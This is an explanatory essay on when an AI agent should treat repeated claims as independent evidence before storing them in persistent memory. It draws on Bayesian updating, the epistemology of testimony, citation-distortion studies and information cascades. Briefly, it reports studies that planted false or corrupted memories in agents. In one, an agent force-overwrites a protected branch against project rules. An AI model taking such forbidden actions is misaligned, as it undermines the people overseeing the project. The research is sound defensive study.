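# What should count as independent evidence before an agent updates its lasting beliefs

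## Why repeated claims and independent claims differ

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, reading pages, running programs and acting on the results. Many agents now keep a persistent memory, which is a store of notes that remains after the session ends. Such an agent repeatedly meets the same claim on web pages, in messages, in tool output and in its own notes. Each time, it has to judge whether the claim is new evidence or a repeat of evidence it already has. Roughly, pieces of evidence are independent when each has its own connection to the facts. This problem is older than language models. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, traces it through the philosophy of testimony, the combining of expert forecasts, and sensor networks in which an estimate can return to the estimator that sent it.

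A coding agent working on a project that uses an older database might read in five places that a software library the project depends on has dropped support for that database. One is a forum post, three are blog posts copied from it, and the fifth is the library's release note, the maintainers' published list of changes in a new version. The agent could also test the claim itself by installing the new version and trying to connect to the database. If it accepts the claim, it may write a note to memory, and later sessions on the project will start from that note.

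A claim is a statement that may be true or false, here that the library has dropped support. A report is one statement of the claim that reaches the agent, and a source is the person, page or tool that makes it. An origin is the observation or document from which a report ultimately derives. The example has one claim, five reports, five sources and two origins: the forum poster's experience and the maintainers' record of their work. The blog posts are copies, because they restate the forum post and add no information about the claim. An echo is a copy that appears to the agent to be a separate report.

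The count of two origins assumes that the forum poster upgraded and hit a connection error, which the pages may not show. If the poster had only read the release note, all five reports would trace back to that one document, and their wording could be exactly the same. Bara gives a parallel case from finance. Three analysts predict that a firm will default, one from its audited accounts, one from bank payment data and one from interviews with suppliers. Three other analysts make the same prediction with different, detailed arguments, but they drew all of them from one credit-rating report, so the second group has only one piece of evidence.

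### How an agent's memory works

A language model carries nothing from one session to the next by itself. It works from a context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, begins every session with a fresh context window. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, knowledge carries over through instruction files that the user writes and notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences.

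Notes of the second kind begin with extraction, in which a model reads a conversation or document and writes down what seems worth keeping. GitHub (2026) gives an example from the memory of its Copilot agents. While reviewing a proposed change, an agent finds the same version number in three files. It stores a subject ("API version synchronization"), the fact that the three numbers must match, citations to the three lines of code, and a reason (a mismatch can break the integration).

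The agent then stores the record, often with some history attached. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that shows which agent and which session a memory came from. That is useful for undoing a bad write, but the session that produced a memory is not the origin of the claim. For the database claim, the log would lead back to the afternoon when the agent read the blog posts, and it would lead to the forum post only if the agent had kept that link when it wrote the note.

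Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for a feature in research preview, explains that memory stores accumulate duplicates, contradictions and stale entries over many sessions. A "dream" consolidates a store by reading it together with 1 to 100 past transcripts and producing a new store, with duplicates merged and contradicted entries replaced by the latest value. The old store is unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

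The last step is retrieval. Copilot adds a repository's most recent memories to the prompt at the start of a session, while many other systems search for notes similar in meaning to the current task. The agent then acts on those memories or notes. A lasting belief is a claim that later sessions will use in this way without rechecking it.

Fewer studies of agent memory deal with checking stored claims than with storing or retrieving them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with persistent state and found 269 that deal with retrieval, 200 with writing and 87 with validating what the agent wrote. GitHub's design includes such a check. Before an agent uses a stored fact, it opens the cited lines of code, and if they contradict the fact, it stores a correction. The system also deletes entries that go unused for 28 days, according to GitHub's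 documentation. When GitHub's engineers planted false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent citations, the agents caught them in all the test cases. The check works well because the agent can compare the stored fact with the code in the repository. A note about an outside library might instead cite a blog post, and reopening it would confirm only that the post still contains the claim.

### What a wrong memory costs

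An error stored in memory returns whenever the agent retrieves it, while an error in a single answer does not carry over to a fresh session. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a corrupted memory on 150 coding tasks by changing a single memory record and holding everything else fixed. The agent reached a correct and safe outcome in 80.7% of cases with the correct record and 38.7% with the corrupted one. The share of cases with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%. In one illustration, the agent relies on a stale note that a branch of the code is unprotected and forces an overwrite that the project's rules forbid.

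Peng and colleagues also ran sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and the workspace between tasks so that only memory carried over. Agents with the correct record completed 91.7% of the later tasks, and agents with the corrupted record completed 1.0%. Agents with no memory completed none, so the tasks required the record, and the sequences are better evidence of how long an error lasts than of how much worse it is than ignorance. The 150 cases allow a better comparison of error with ignorance. Agents with a corrupted record often did damage, while agents whose record had been deleted mostly failed to finish. Deleting the record left correct outcomes at 45.3%, not far above the figure for a corrupted record, but reduced unsafe actions to 9.3%.

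Question answering also depends on the stored text. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points in three models. In the same paper, memories that were repeatedly rewritten drifted on when an event happened and whether it was planned, uncertain or done. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not be the only cause. Still, rewriting could turn "the maintainers plan to drop support" into "the library has dropped support" without anyone making a new observation. In tests with *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that scores extraction, updating and answering separately, errors accumulated and grew from step to step.

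Removing such an error later takes more than correcting the conversation. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 144 multi-turn interactions with small models and then tried different repairs. Correcting the follow-up questions that the error had shaped removed 27.5% of the remaining error, correcting the memory removed 70.2%, and doing both removed 98.3%. Deleting a bad note may not be enough either, because the agent's records of what it did under a wrong rule remain after the rule is deleted, and a model may infer the same rule from them again (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026, *More Memory, Worse Agents*).

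The agent should therefore be careful before it writes the note about the database. How careful it should be depends on how much evidence the five reports provide together, which we can calculate using probability theory.

### Adding up reports in odds

Bayesian updating is the rule for changing a probability when evidence arrives. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 to odds of 4. To go back, divide the odds by one plus the odds. The agent's odds before it sees a report are its prior odds. The report's likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then:

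posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. *Bayesian Updating* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014), an MIT course reading, shows why the prior matters as much as the evidence. Its example is Marfan syndrome, a genetic disease that affects about 1 person in 15,000. In its illustrative figures, 70% of people with the disease have certain eye problems, compared with 7% of people without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. A person with the eye problems still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the disease, because the disease is so rare.

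Suppose the coding agent starts with no view, so its prior is 0.5 and its odds are 1, and that each source is right 70% of the time. If the library has dropped support, the source has a 70% chance of reporting it. If the library has not, the source has a 30% chance of reporting it anyway, perhaps because the forum poster mistook a wrong password for a missing feature. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.33. One report therefore moves the odds from 1 to about 2.33, a probability of 0.70.

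An agent that already has one report should consider how probable a second report is *given the first*, both if the claim is true and if it is false. A blogger who pastes in whatever the forum post contains will produce the same blog post in both cases. Each probability is 1, so their ratio is 1, and the agent's confidence in the claim stays at 0.70 even after a hundred such blog posts.

If the second report instead comes from someone who knows nothing of the first and makes separate mistakes, then once the truth of the claim is fixed, the first report doesn't change the probability of the second. This is conditional independence, the kind of independence the calculation requires. The agent can therefore multiply the odds by the second report's full ratio of 2.33, which raises them to 5.44, a probability of 0.845. A third report that is independent in the same way raises the odds to 12.7,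 a probability of 0.927.

The independence has to be conditional because good reports on the same question are never independent in the plain sense. They tend to agree simply because they track the same fact. Orloff and Bloom illustrate this with five dice of 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone picks a die at random and rolls it twice, getting 7 and then 11. For any particular die, the first roll doesn't affect the second. But an observer who doesn't know which die it is learns from the 7 that it has at least 8 sides, which raises the observer's probability of an 11 on the second roll from 2.7% to 3.7%. Two honest witnesses' reports are linked in the same way because both depend on the truth, and this link is harmless. Multiplying the evidence goes wrong when the reports are linked in a way that would make the witnesses agree even if they were wrong.

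| Reports the agent has | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | prior | 1 | 0.50 |
| One report | 1 × 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| One report and an exact copy | 2.33 × 1 | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| Two independent reports | 2.33 × 2.33 | 5.44 | 0.845 |
| Three independent reports | 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33 | 12.7 | 0.927 |
| All five in the example, wrongly treated as independent | 2.33 multiplied five times | 69 | 0.986 |

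With two origins, the agent's five reports justify a probability of 0.845. If the agent multiplies all five ratios, it gets 0.986 and believes its chance of being wrong is about 1 in 70, when it is closer to 1 in 6. These figures simplify by treating all sources as equally reliable. Maintainers know their own library, so their release note should get a larger ratio than a stranger's forum post, and the agent's own test might warrant a larger one still. A test that gives the right answer 95% of the time has a ratio of 19, which is more than the combined ratio of three independent reports that are each 70% reliable.

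### Two opposite errors

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) uses the term "false corroboration" for an agent's mistake of treating summaries, search snippets or paraphrases of one upstream source as an independent consensus. Some memory designs can allow this mistake. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) designed *RecMem* to save money. It keeps raw exchanges in a cheap first layer, and a language model turns them into longer-term memories only when a new exchange resembles enough earlier ones. They recommend a threshold of four for long, task-oriented work and five for casual conversation. The method cut the cost of building memories by up to 87% and answered questions more accurately than three existing systems. But the trigger measures how similar the exchanges are and ignores where their claims came from. If the five reports about the database came up in five similar exchanges, the fifth would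 meet the threshold of four, even though four of the five reports came from one forum post.

A memory that stores probabilities can make the same mistake. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a probability to each stored conclusion so that the agent keeps track of its uncertainty. Each supporting observation removes a fraction of the remaining doubt, up to a ceiling of 0.99, and the formula has no term for whether two observations share an origin. If the probability starts at 0.70 and each of the three blog posts removes 40% of the remaining doubt, it rises to 0.82, 0.89 and then 0.94, although the agent has learned nothing new since the forum post.

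Bara tested this with language-model agents that extracted information from synthetic documents. Bara raised the number of reports drawn from a single document from 1 to 32 and combined them as if they were independent to produce a range of estimates. The added reports narrowed the range without making it more accurate, so the share of cases in which it contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%.

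The opposite error is to discard real confirmation because it looks like repetition. Independent observers often describe a simple fact in nearly the same words. There are only a few ways, for example, to write that a library no longer supports a database. Bara tested whether a method that groups similar reports could recover which sources they came from. Changing the reports' wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of source documents shifted it by only 0.04, which was indistinguishable from no change. A filter like this would miss a copy that a blogger had completely reworded and would discard an independent report that happened to use the same phrase as another.

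Merging duplicates during consolidation carries this risk, unless the merged note records where each report came from. Suppose the forum post and the release note both contain the words "no longer supports", and the agent files them as one item. Its confidence in the claim stays at 0.70, when the two reports together justify 0.845. If the agent stores only claims above 0.8, it will leave this one out, and in the next session it may upgrade the library and break the project's connection to its database.

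## What makes two reports independent

An agent has to decide whether a new report is independent of the ones it already has, so that it avoids both counting copies as new evidence and discarding real confirmation. Philosophers and computer scientists have defined independence in at least three ways. The definitions agree about simple cases. Under all of them, a blog post pasted from a forum post is not independent of it, and two developers who upgrade the library separately and make separate mistakes are independent. The definitions disagree about many other cases, such as a blogger who checks a claim before repeating it, or two strangers who use the same faulty tool.

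### Three definitions

The most intuitive definition is separate ancestry, which means that the two reports come from different origins. An agent can often investigate ancestry by following links and comparing dates.

Conditional independence is defined by probabilities rather than by the reports' history. Two reports are conditionally independent if, once it is fixed whether the claim is true, neither report changes the probability of the other. Elliott Sober discussed this condition in 1989 for two pieces of evidence about a common cause, and Branden Fitelson showed in 2001 why it allows the agent to multiply likelihood ratios. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, describe such sources as responding only to the fact they report on. A source of this kind may be wrong, but the other sources' reports don't affect its answer.

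Bara starts from what a report adds. This definition uses mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average. Let Θ be the fact in question, R the reports the agent already has, and Z a new report. Z is an "epistemic Sybil extension" of R if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

In other words, once the agent knows R, learning Z does not change the probability of the claim. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one party acts under many identities, but an honest blogger who pastes in the forum post also produces an epistemic Sybil. Whether a report is an epistemic Sybil depends on what the agent already has, so the blog post is informative only to an agent that has not read the forum post.

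### Where the definitions disagree

Sources that neither copied each other nor drew on a common source can still make the same mistakes. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) imagines two methods of telling a chicken's sex, one from its head movements and the other from its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. One person judges a chicken to be female from its head movements, while millions judge it to be male from its strut. An onlooker who knows all this should consider the two answers equally probable. Each of the millions may have discovered the method alone, but they all misjudge the same chickens. Without the dissenter, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether one person used the strut or millions did.

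Something similar happens if two developers at different companies test the new version of the library with the same outdated driver, the program that connects it to the database. Both get a connection error and report that the library has dropped support. If the driver is at fault, the second developer was bound to get the same error as the first, even though they have never heard of each other. Bara gives the example of separate sensors exposed to the same environmental noise, and points out that a record of where reports came from cannot rule out every hidden common cause. It is also not enough for each source to think for itself. Wright (2024), in *Value of independence between experts*, distinguishes experts who decide autonomously from experts whose opinions are probabilistically independent, and criticises a proof that treats the two as equivalent.

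Reports can also share an origin and still each add something. In a long release note, maintainers might write that they have removed the database driver and that users can install it separately. If one blogger mentions only the removal and another mentions the separate driver, the second post should change the agent's mind about whether upgrading will break the project. A second reading can help even when both readers look for the same fact. *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2025) gives the example of two medical professionals separately examining the same case data, which is useful when the data are technical and easy to misread.

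Language models make it harder to distinguish a copy from a new report. Bara notes that a model told only to paraphrase a report may correct it or add to it using knowledge from training. The model's summary of the forum post might therefore contain true information that the post lacked, but the summary's recorded ancestry would not show this.

A report can be hard to predict and still add nothing. In another of Barnett's cases, Beth answers logic problems correctly five times out of six. Chad copies her answer unless he rolls a six on a die, in which case he gives the opposite answer. Chad is fairly reliable, since he is right about 72% of the time, and nobody can be sure in advance that he will agree with Beth. But for someone who has seen Beth's answer, Chad's answer shows only whether he rolled a six. Someone who sees Chad's answer first, though, should be 72% confident in it, and 83%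 confident after learning that Beth agrees. An agent that has read an imperfect copy of a report can therefore still learn from the original.

Some kinds of dependence make agreement more valuable. If Beth and Chad are each right five times out of six and make separate mistakes, their agreement justifies a confidence of 25/26, or about 96%. Suppose instead they are good at different topics and never get the same problem wrong. Their answers are then not conditionally independent, because when one is wrong the other must be right, and this dependence means they are certainly right whenever they agree.

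| Case | Separate ancestry? | Conditionally independent? | Does the second report add information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forum post and a pasted copy | No | No | No |
| Two developers who make separate mistakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two developers who were bound to get the same result from one driver | Yes | No | No |
| Two careful readings of an ambiguous release note | No | No | Yes |
| An original and a randomly garbled copy | No | No | No |
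| Two testers who never make the same mistake | Yes | No | Yes, more than if they were independent |

The last column is the one that matters for deciding what to believe. Ancestry is usually the easiest of the three to investigate, and it is good but not conclusive evidence about the other two. Bara proved that identical reports can call for different conclusions, so the text of the reports does not settle the other two either.

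People seem to recognise dependence more readily than they adjust for it. Madsen and colleagues asked 465 participants to judge whether a warehouse fire was arson. After reading one investigator's report, participants chose between consulting a second investigator who had seen that report and one who had not. Most preferred the one who had not, except when both candidates came from different companies than the first investigator and used different evidence. But when participants read both candidates' reports, they changed their beliefs by about the same amount for each. The design may have hidden a difference, because everyone read both reports and had to imagine having read only one.

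### Whether a follower's agreement counts

Philosophers have argued most about people who adopt their opinions from someone else. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions, so a rule that gave weight to every reliable person would count each of them. Goldman argued that a listener who has already heard the guru should give them no weight at all. The argument uses the likelihood ratio of the follower's agreement once the leader's opinion is known:

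P(follower agrees | leader believes the claim, and it is true) ÷ P(follower agrees | leader believes the claim, and it is false)

The ratio is 1 for a blind follower, as it is for the pasted blog posts. It is also 1 for a follower who agrees with the leader only 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether the leader is right or wrong. Goldman calls both followers non-discriminating reflectors. A follower adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the leader is right than when the leader is wrong.

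Suppose the leader is right 70% of the time, and a follower repeats 90% of the leader's true claims and 60% of the false ones. The follower might be a blogger who tests claims before repeating them and catches some of the mistakes. Starting from even odds, the leader's report raises the odds that a claim is true to 2.33, a probability of 0.70. The follower's repetition has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the odds to 3.5 and the probability to about 0.78. A fully independent source that is right 70% of the time would raise the probability to about 0.84.

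The follower's silence would be stronger evidence than the agreement. This follower declines to repeat 10% of true claims and 40% of false ones. That ratio of 0.25 would reduce the probability from 0.70 to about 0.37. An agent that searches for a claim will find the bloggers who repeated it but will rarely notice those who tested it and wrote nothing. If it counts only the agreements, it will be overconfident even if its estimate of each follower is correct.

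Goldman describes two ways a believer can provide better evidence than someone who blindly follows a leader. The believer may have formed the opinion independently of the leader, as a separate eyewitness would, or may have tested the leader's reasons against objections the leader never considered. Without evidence that believers did either, an agent need not side with the majority. Three independent sources that are each right 70% of the time outweigh a hundred blind followers of one equally reliable leader, because the hundred count as one source.

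John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a listener who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field very often take opinions from the same third person, even if they never influence each other directly. An agent reading about software has even more reason to avoid Pollock's assumption, since republishing a post takes almost no effort.

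Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with Coady's weather forecaster example. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record all rely on the forecast, a newcomer has more reason to believe it. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at choosing a forecaster. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive for climate science, where even scientists who take a colleague's conclusions on trust have some skill in judging which colleagues to trust.

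In 2013 Jennifer Lackey made a related argument about people who are equally well informed and competent. One of them can depend completely on another's opinion and still exercise judgment, by assessing the other's reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the opinion with what they already know. Alves and Posselt give the example of two food analysts who disagree about whether a pizza contained gluten. A third analyst, who never examined the pizza, hears both explanations and sides with the colleague she knows and trusts. On Lackey's view, the third analyst's opinion adds support. A parrot's opinion would not, but Lackey attributes this to the parrot's irrationality rather than to its dependence.

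Barnett's chickens are a problem for that explanation, because the millions who use the strut are all rational and competent, yet still count as one. Barnett instead asks whether someone who knew the first opinion could have been certain in advance what the second would be. If Chad checks whether Beth is reliable before he copies her, and we don't know what he will conclude, we learn from his agreement that he trusts her. If we already know that he trusts her, we learn nothing more from his agreement. His good opinion of Beth would be just as informative if he fell ill and missed the exam.

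This removes much of the disagreement, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose half of leaders are good and right 90% of the time, and the other half are poor and right 50% of the time, so an unknown leader is right 70% of the time. A follower adopts every claim from 80% of the good leaders and 40% of the poor ones, without examining any claim. When an unknown leader makes a claim, this follower will agree about 66% of the time if it is true and 47% if it is false, because true claims come more often from good leaders. The follower's agreement is therefore about 1.4 times as likely when the claim is true, which raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.70 to 0.77.

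More followers who chose the leader separately would raise the probability further, but never above 0.90, because they can establish only that the leader is a good one. If the agent already knew that, the followers would add nothing. So Coady and Lackey are right that a choice of whom to follow can be evidence, and Goldman is right that repetition adds nothing once the agent has accounted for that choice.

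Coady extends the argument to rumours. People prefer not to look gullible, so they tend to pass on only what they find plausible, and many people have therefore judged a widespread rumour plausible. Alexandra objects that people also find a claim plausible because it fits false beliefs they share, as with the medieval accusations of ritual murder against Jews, so their judgments are not probabilistically independent. Alexandra accepts the finding, reported since the 1940s, that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so as they spread. In a workplace, the subject matters to those who hear the rumour, several of them can check it, and a person who spreads falsehoods gets a reputation for it. A blogger who copies posts to attract visitors may face none of these pressures.

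### When a source's reliability is unknown

The calculations so far assumed that the agent knows how reliable each source is. Bovens and Hartmann also consider an agent that knows only that its sources are better than chance and less than perfect. They propose calculating the claim's probability for every reliability in that range and averaging the results. If the claim starts with a probability of 0.5, one report raises it to about 0.69, two independent reports to 0.79 and three to 0.84.

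This average gives each possible reliability the same weight before and after the reports arrive. A full Bayesian calculation would also update the weights, because agreement is evidence about the sources as well as the claim. Suppose a scanner examines a library's code and flags features that the maintainers have removed. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the scanner works, in which case it is always right. Otherwise, it flags any feature with 20% probability, independently on each run. If the scanner flags the database feature, the probability that the feature is gone rises from 50% to 69%, and the probability that the scanner works rises from 20% to 38%. If a second scanner of the same type, whose chance of working is independent of the first's, also flags the feature, the probability that the first one works rises to 46%.

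The agent could instead run the first scanner again. According to the variety-of-evidence thesis, evidence from varied sources supports a claim more than the same amount of evidence from one source, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann's 2003 book, *Bayesian Epistemology*, showed that the thesis has exceptions, including the scanner case.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the feature is gone |
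|---|---|---|
| One flag | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| Flags from two scanners | 5.06 | 0.84 |
| Two flags from one scanner, if a broken one errs afresh on each run | 7.25 | 0.88 |
| Two flags from one scanner, if a broken one always repeats its answer | 2.25 | 0.69 |

A broken scanner rarely flags the same feature twice by chance, so a second flag is strong evidence that the scanner works. The probability that it works rises to 0.76, and if it works, the claim is true. In general, let *r* be the probability that a source works and *a* the probability that a broken source gives a positive answer. Two positive answers from one source provide more support than one from each of two sources when

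(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) > 1/2

The agent must therefore doubt the source and think that a broken source would rarely give this answer. With the figures above, the product is 0.64. If a broken scanner flagged half of all features, the product would be 0.40, and two scanners would be better than one.

François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources are often biased instead of random. As the last row of the table shows, running a biased scanner again adds nothing because it gives the same wrong answer every time, so using a second scanner is always better. But Claveau also found that when independence comes in degrees, more independence does not always mean more support. Claveau and Grenier (2019) then found exceptions however likely the sources were to be unreliable, and concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. Barbara Osimani and Jürgen Landes used a more realistic model,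 in which good instruments make occasional random errors and biased ones are not completely biased. They still found exceptions to the thesis, but in a considerably smaller range of cases.

An agent usually learns more from a different check than from repeating the same one. A web page contains the same text each time the agent opens it, and most programs give the same output for the same input, so repeating the check seldom tests whether the source is reliable. But if a test sometimes fails because of a slow network, it may be worth running it again before looking for a different one.

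### Why a large group can stay uncertain

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent given the truth, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows. In 2004 Franz Dietrich and Christian List questioned the independence assumption. Jurors do not observe the crime but all hear the same evidence, so their votes depend on the truth only through that evidence. According to Bara's summary of their result, the theorem's guarantee can then fail, and the evidence can mislead even jurors who are as competent as possible.

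Suppose a jury's shared evidence points to the right verdict in 90% of trials, and each juror separately interprets it correctly 70% of the time. A juror is right either by interpreting good evidence correctly (0.9 × 0.7) or by misinterpreting misleading evidence (0.1 × 0.3), which makes 66% in total. A majority of three jurors is right about 73% of the time, a majority of 11 about 84%, and a majority of 101 about 90%. Adding more jurors barely improves accuracy, because a large jury is nearly certain to work out which way the evidence points and so will be wrong in the 10% of trials where the evidence is misleading. If 101 jurors were each right 66% of the time on separate evidence, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

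A hundred bloggers who each read the release note carefully are in the same position as the jury. Their reports can make the agent almost certain of what the note means, but the agent's confidence in the claim cannot exceed its confidence that the note is correct. If the note could not be wrong, the bloggers' separate misreadings would be the only source of error, and their reports would be conditionally independent even though they share an origin.

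### A question the agent can ask

An agent will rarely have the figures for these calculations, but it can ask whether each report would probably have reached it even if the claim were false, given what it already holds. The answer limits how strongly the report can support the claim. If the report had a 60% chance of arriving when the claim was false, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67. With a 90% chance, the limit is about 1.11. If the chance is low, the agent still has to ask how probable the report would be if the claim were true, because a report that was improbable either way may also be worth little.

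Once the agent has read the forum post, the three blog posts add almost nothing, because the agent would probably have seen them whether or not the library had dropped support. The release note is stronger evidence, because maintainers rarely announce that they have removed a feature when they have not. The agent's ratio of 2.33 for the forum post may be too high. If thousands of developers upgrade, a few will mistype a password, and a search for the claim is likely to find any who blamed the library.

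The agent should ask the same question about its own test before running it. If it uses the same outdated driver as the forum poster, the connection might fail whether or not the library still supports the database. With a current driver and a password that works on the old version, the connection would be much less likely to fail if the library still supported the database.

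## Tracing reports back to a shared origin

An agent needs to know where a report came from to judge whether it would have received the report even if the claim were false. Tracing five pages about a database may take only a few minutes of following links. Researchers have traced claims this way through whole scientific literatures and found far fewer origins than reports.

### A claim about muscle disease

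Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had stated this, and many researchers seemed to accept it as likely or established.

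Greenberg searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, and narrowed 766 candidate papers to 242 that discussed the molecules in question. The next step was to collect every statement about the claim, along with its citations, and note which papers contained experimental data on the claim and which were reviews, animal or cell models, or something else. Greenberg then built a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow to the cited paper.

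Greenberg's network had 675 citations and 220,609 citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. All but 56 of the paths supported the claim. Paths multiply quickly. If 20 papers each cite the same 10 reviews, and each review cites the same 3 experiments, there are 230 citations but 600 paths from the papers to the experiments.

Greenberg then ranked the papers by authority, using a method similar to the one search engines use for web pages. All of the top ten endorsed the claim, but only four contained data on it. Those four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. They also had technical weaknesses, including reagents that could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from. Hundreds of citations therefore led back to one group's experiments, which could all be wrong for the same reason.

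Greenberg found three distortions. One was citation bias, in which authors ignored evidence against the claim. Six papers had data that weakened or refuted it. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. The six papers received 6% of the 214 citations to the experimental work, and the four supportive papers received 94%. Two of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, so authors seem to have avoided the results rather than the researchers.

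Another distortion was amplification, in which support for a claim grows through citations to papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive citation paths increased 777-fold. Of all paths in the network, 95% ran through four reviews by one research group.

Greenberg called the remaining distortion "invention" because authors created facts by how they cited other papers. Some researchers had hypothesized that beta amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear, and later authors cited their papers as if they had established it. Of 37 citations on this point, nine led to papers with no statement about it. In a related distortion, three papers cited a study as confirming the main claim, although it had found no beta amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Over ten years, those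 three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

To see how much the bias mattered, Greenberg simulated a network in which every author who supported the claim also cited the critical data available at the time. In the simulation, five of the six critical papers also became authorities. Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and another reader might have interpreted some statements differently.

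### Endpoints that are not origins

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied Greenberg's method to 3,693 documents to trace the claims that irrigated farming produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of the freshwater people withdraw. About 30% of the documents were endpoints, where a chain of citations stopped. The large number of endpoints gave the impression that many researchers had confirmed the figures independently, but only about 1.5% of the endpoints contained supporting data.

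| Where the citation paths ended | Crop figure | Water figure |
|---|---|---|
| A document that does not contain the figure | 40% | 30% |
| A document that gives the figure without data or a source | 40% | 30% |

Most of the remaining paths ended in original data or in documents the researchers could not obtain. The earliest primary source they found for the crop figure was an estimate of how much *grain* would have to come from irrigated land in 2000, and only one document in the network cited it. Puy and colleagues recalculated both figures from the available data and got ranges of 18–50% for crops and 45–90% for water.

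When an agent traces a claim back through its citations, it should count the last source as the origin only if that source reports something its writer observed, measured or decided. A software library's release note qualifies for claims about what the library supports, because the maintainers decide that. If the last source states the claim without saying how anyone knows it, the origin is unknown. If the last source doesn't contain the claim at all, the chain provides no support for it.

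Even when the original source exists, it may support only a narrower claim than the one the agent has read. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They examined the records of 11,882 hospital patients who received at least one narcotic and found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients without such a history.

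In 2017 Leung and colleagues reported in the same journal that they had found 608 citations of the letter. The citing authors used it as evidence that patients treated with opioids rarely become addicted in 72% of cases, and in 81% they didn't mention that the letter's patients were in hospital. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid painkiller OxyContin entered the market.

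The roughly 440 supportive citations all come from one count of hospital records, which doesn't measure how often people become addicted when they take opioids at home for months. The count may also have missed cases among the hospital patients. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 analysis, told CBS News that hospital databases were very limited in 1980 and that some cases may have been discovered only after patients went home.

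Many authors who cited the letter may never have read it, since the full text was not online until 2010. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* (2026) describes this practice, in which an author learns about a document from a later paper but cites only the original. The citations then look like separate readings of the original, when the authors may all have relied on the same later paper.

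### How agreement stops carrying information

Late reports can be uninformative even if every author gathers evidence and reasons correctly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled people who face the same decision one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see earlier people's decisions but not their evidence.

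*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses three people called Ann, Bob and Carol to explain the model. Suppose they are developers, and each runs a quick test of the new library version that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each then posts a verdict on whether the library has dropped support, without describing the test.

1. Ann has only her own test to go on, so she posts its result: support is gone.
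2. Bob can infer Ann's result from her post. If his test agrees, he posts the same verdict. If his test disagrees, the two results cancel out, and he tosses a coin.
3. Carol sees two posts saying that support is gone. She knows that Ann's test gave that result and that Bob's probably did. Even if her own test shows that the database still works, the evidence from the two posts is stronger, so she posts that support is gone.

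Carol would have posted the same verdict whatever her test showed, so later readers can't learn anything about her test from her post. The next developer is in the same position and will post the same verdict, as will everyone after that. This is an information cascade, in which people act the same way regardless of their own evidence.

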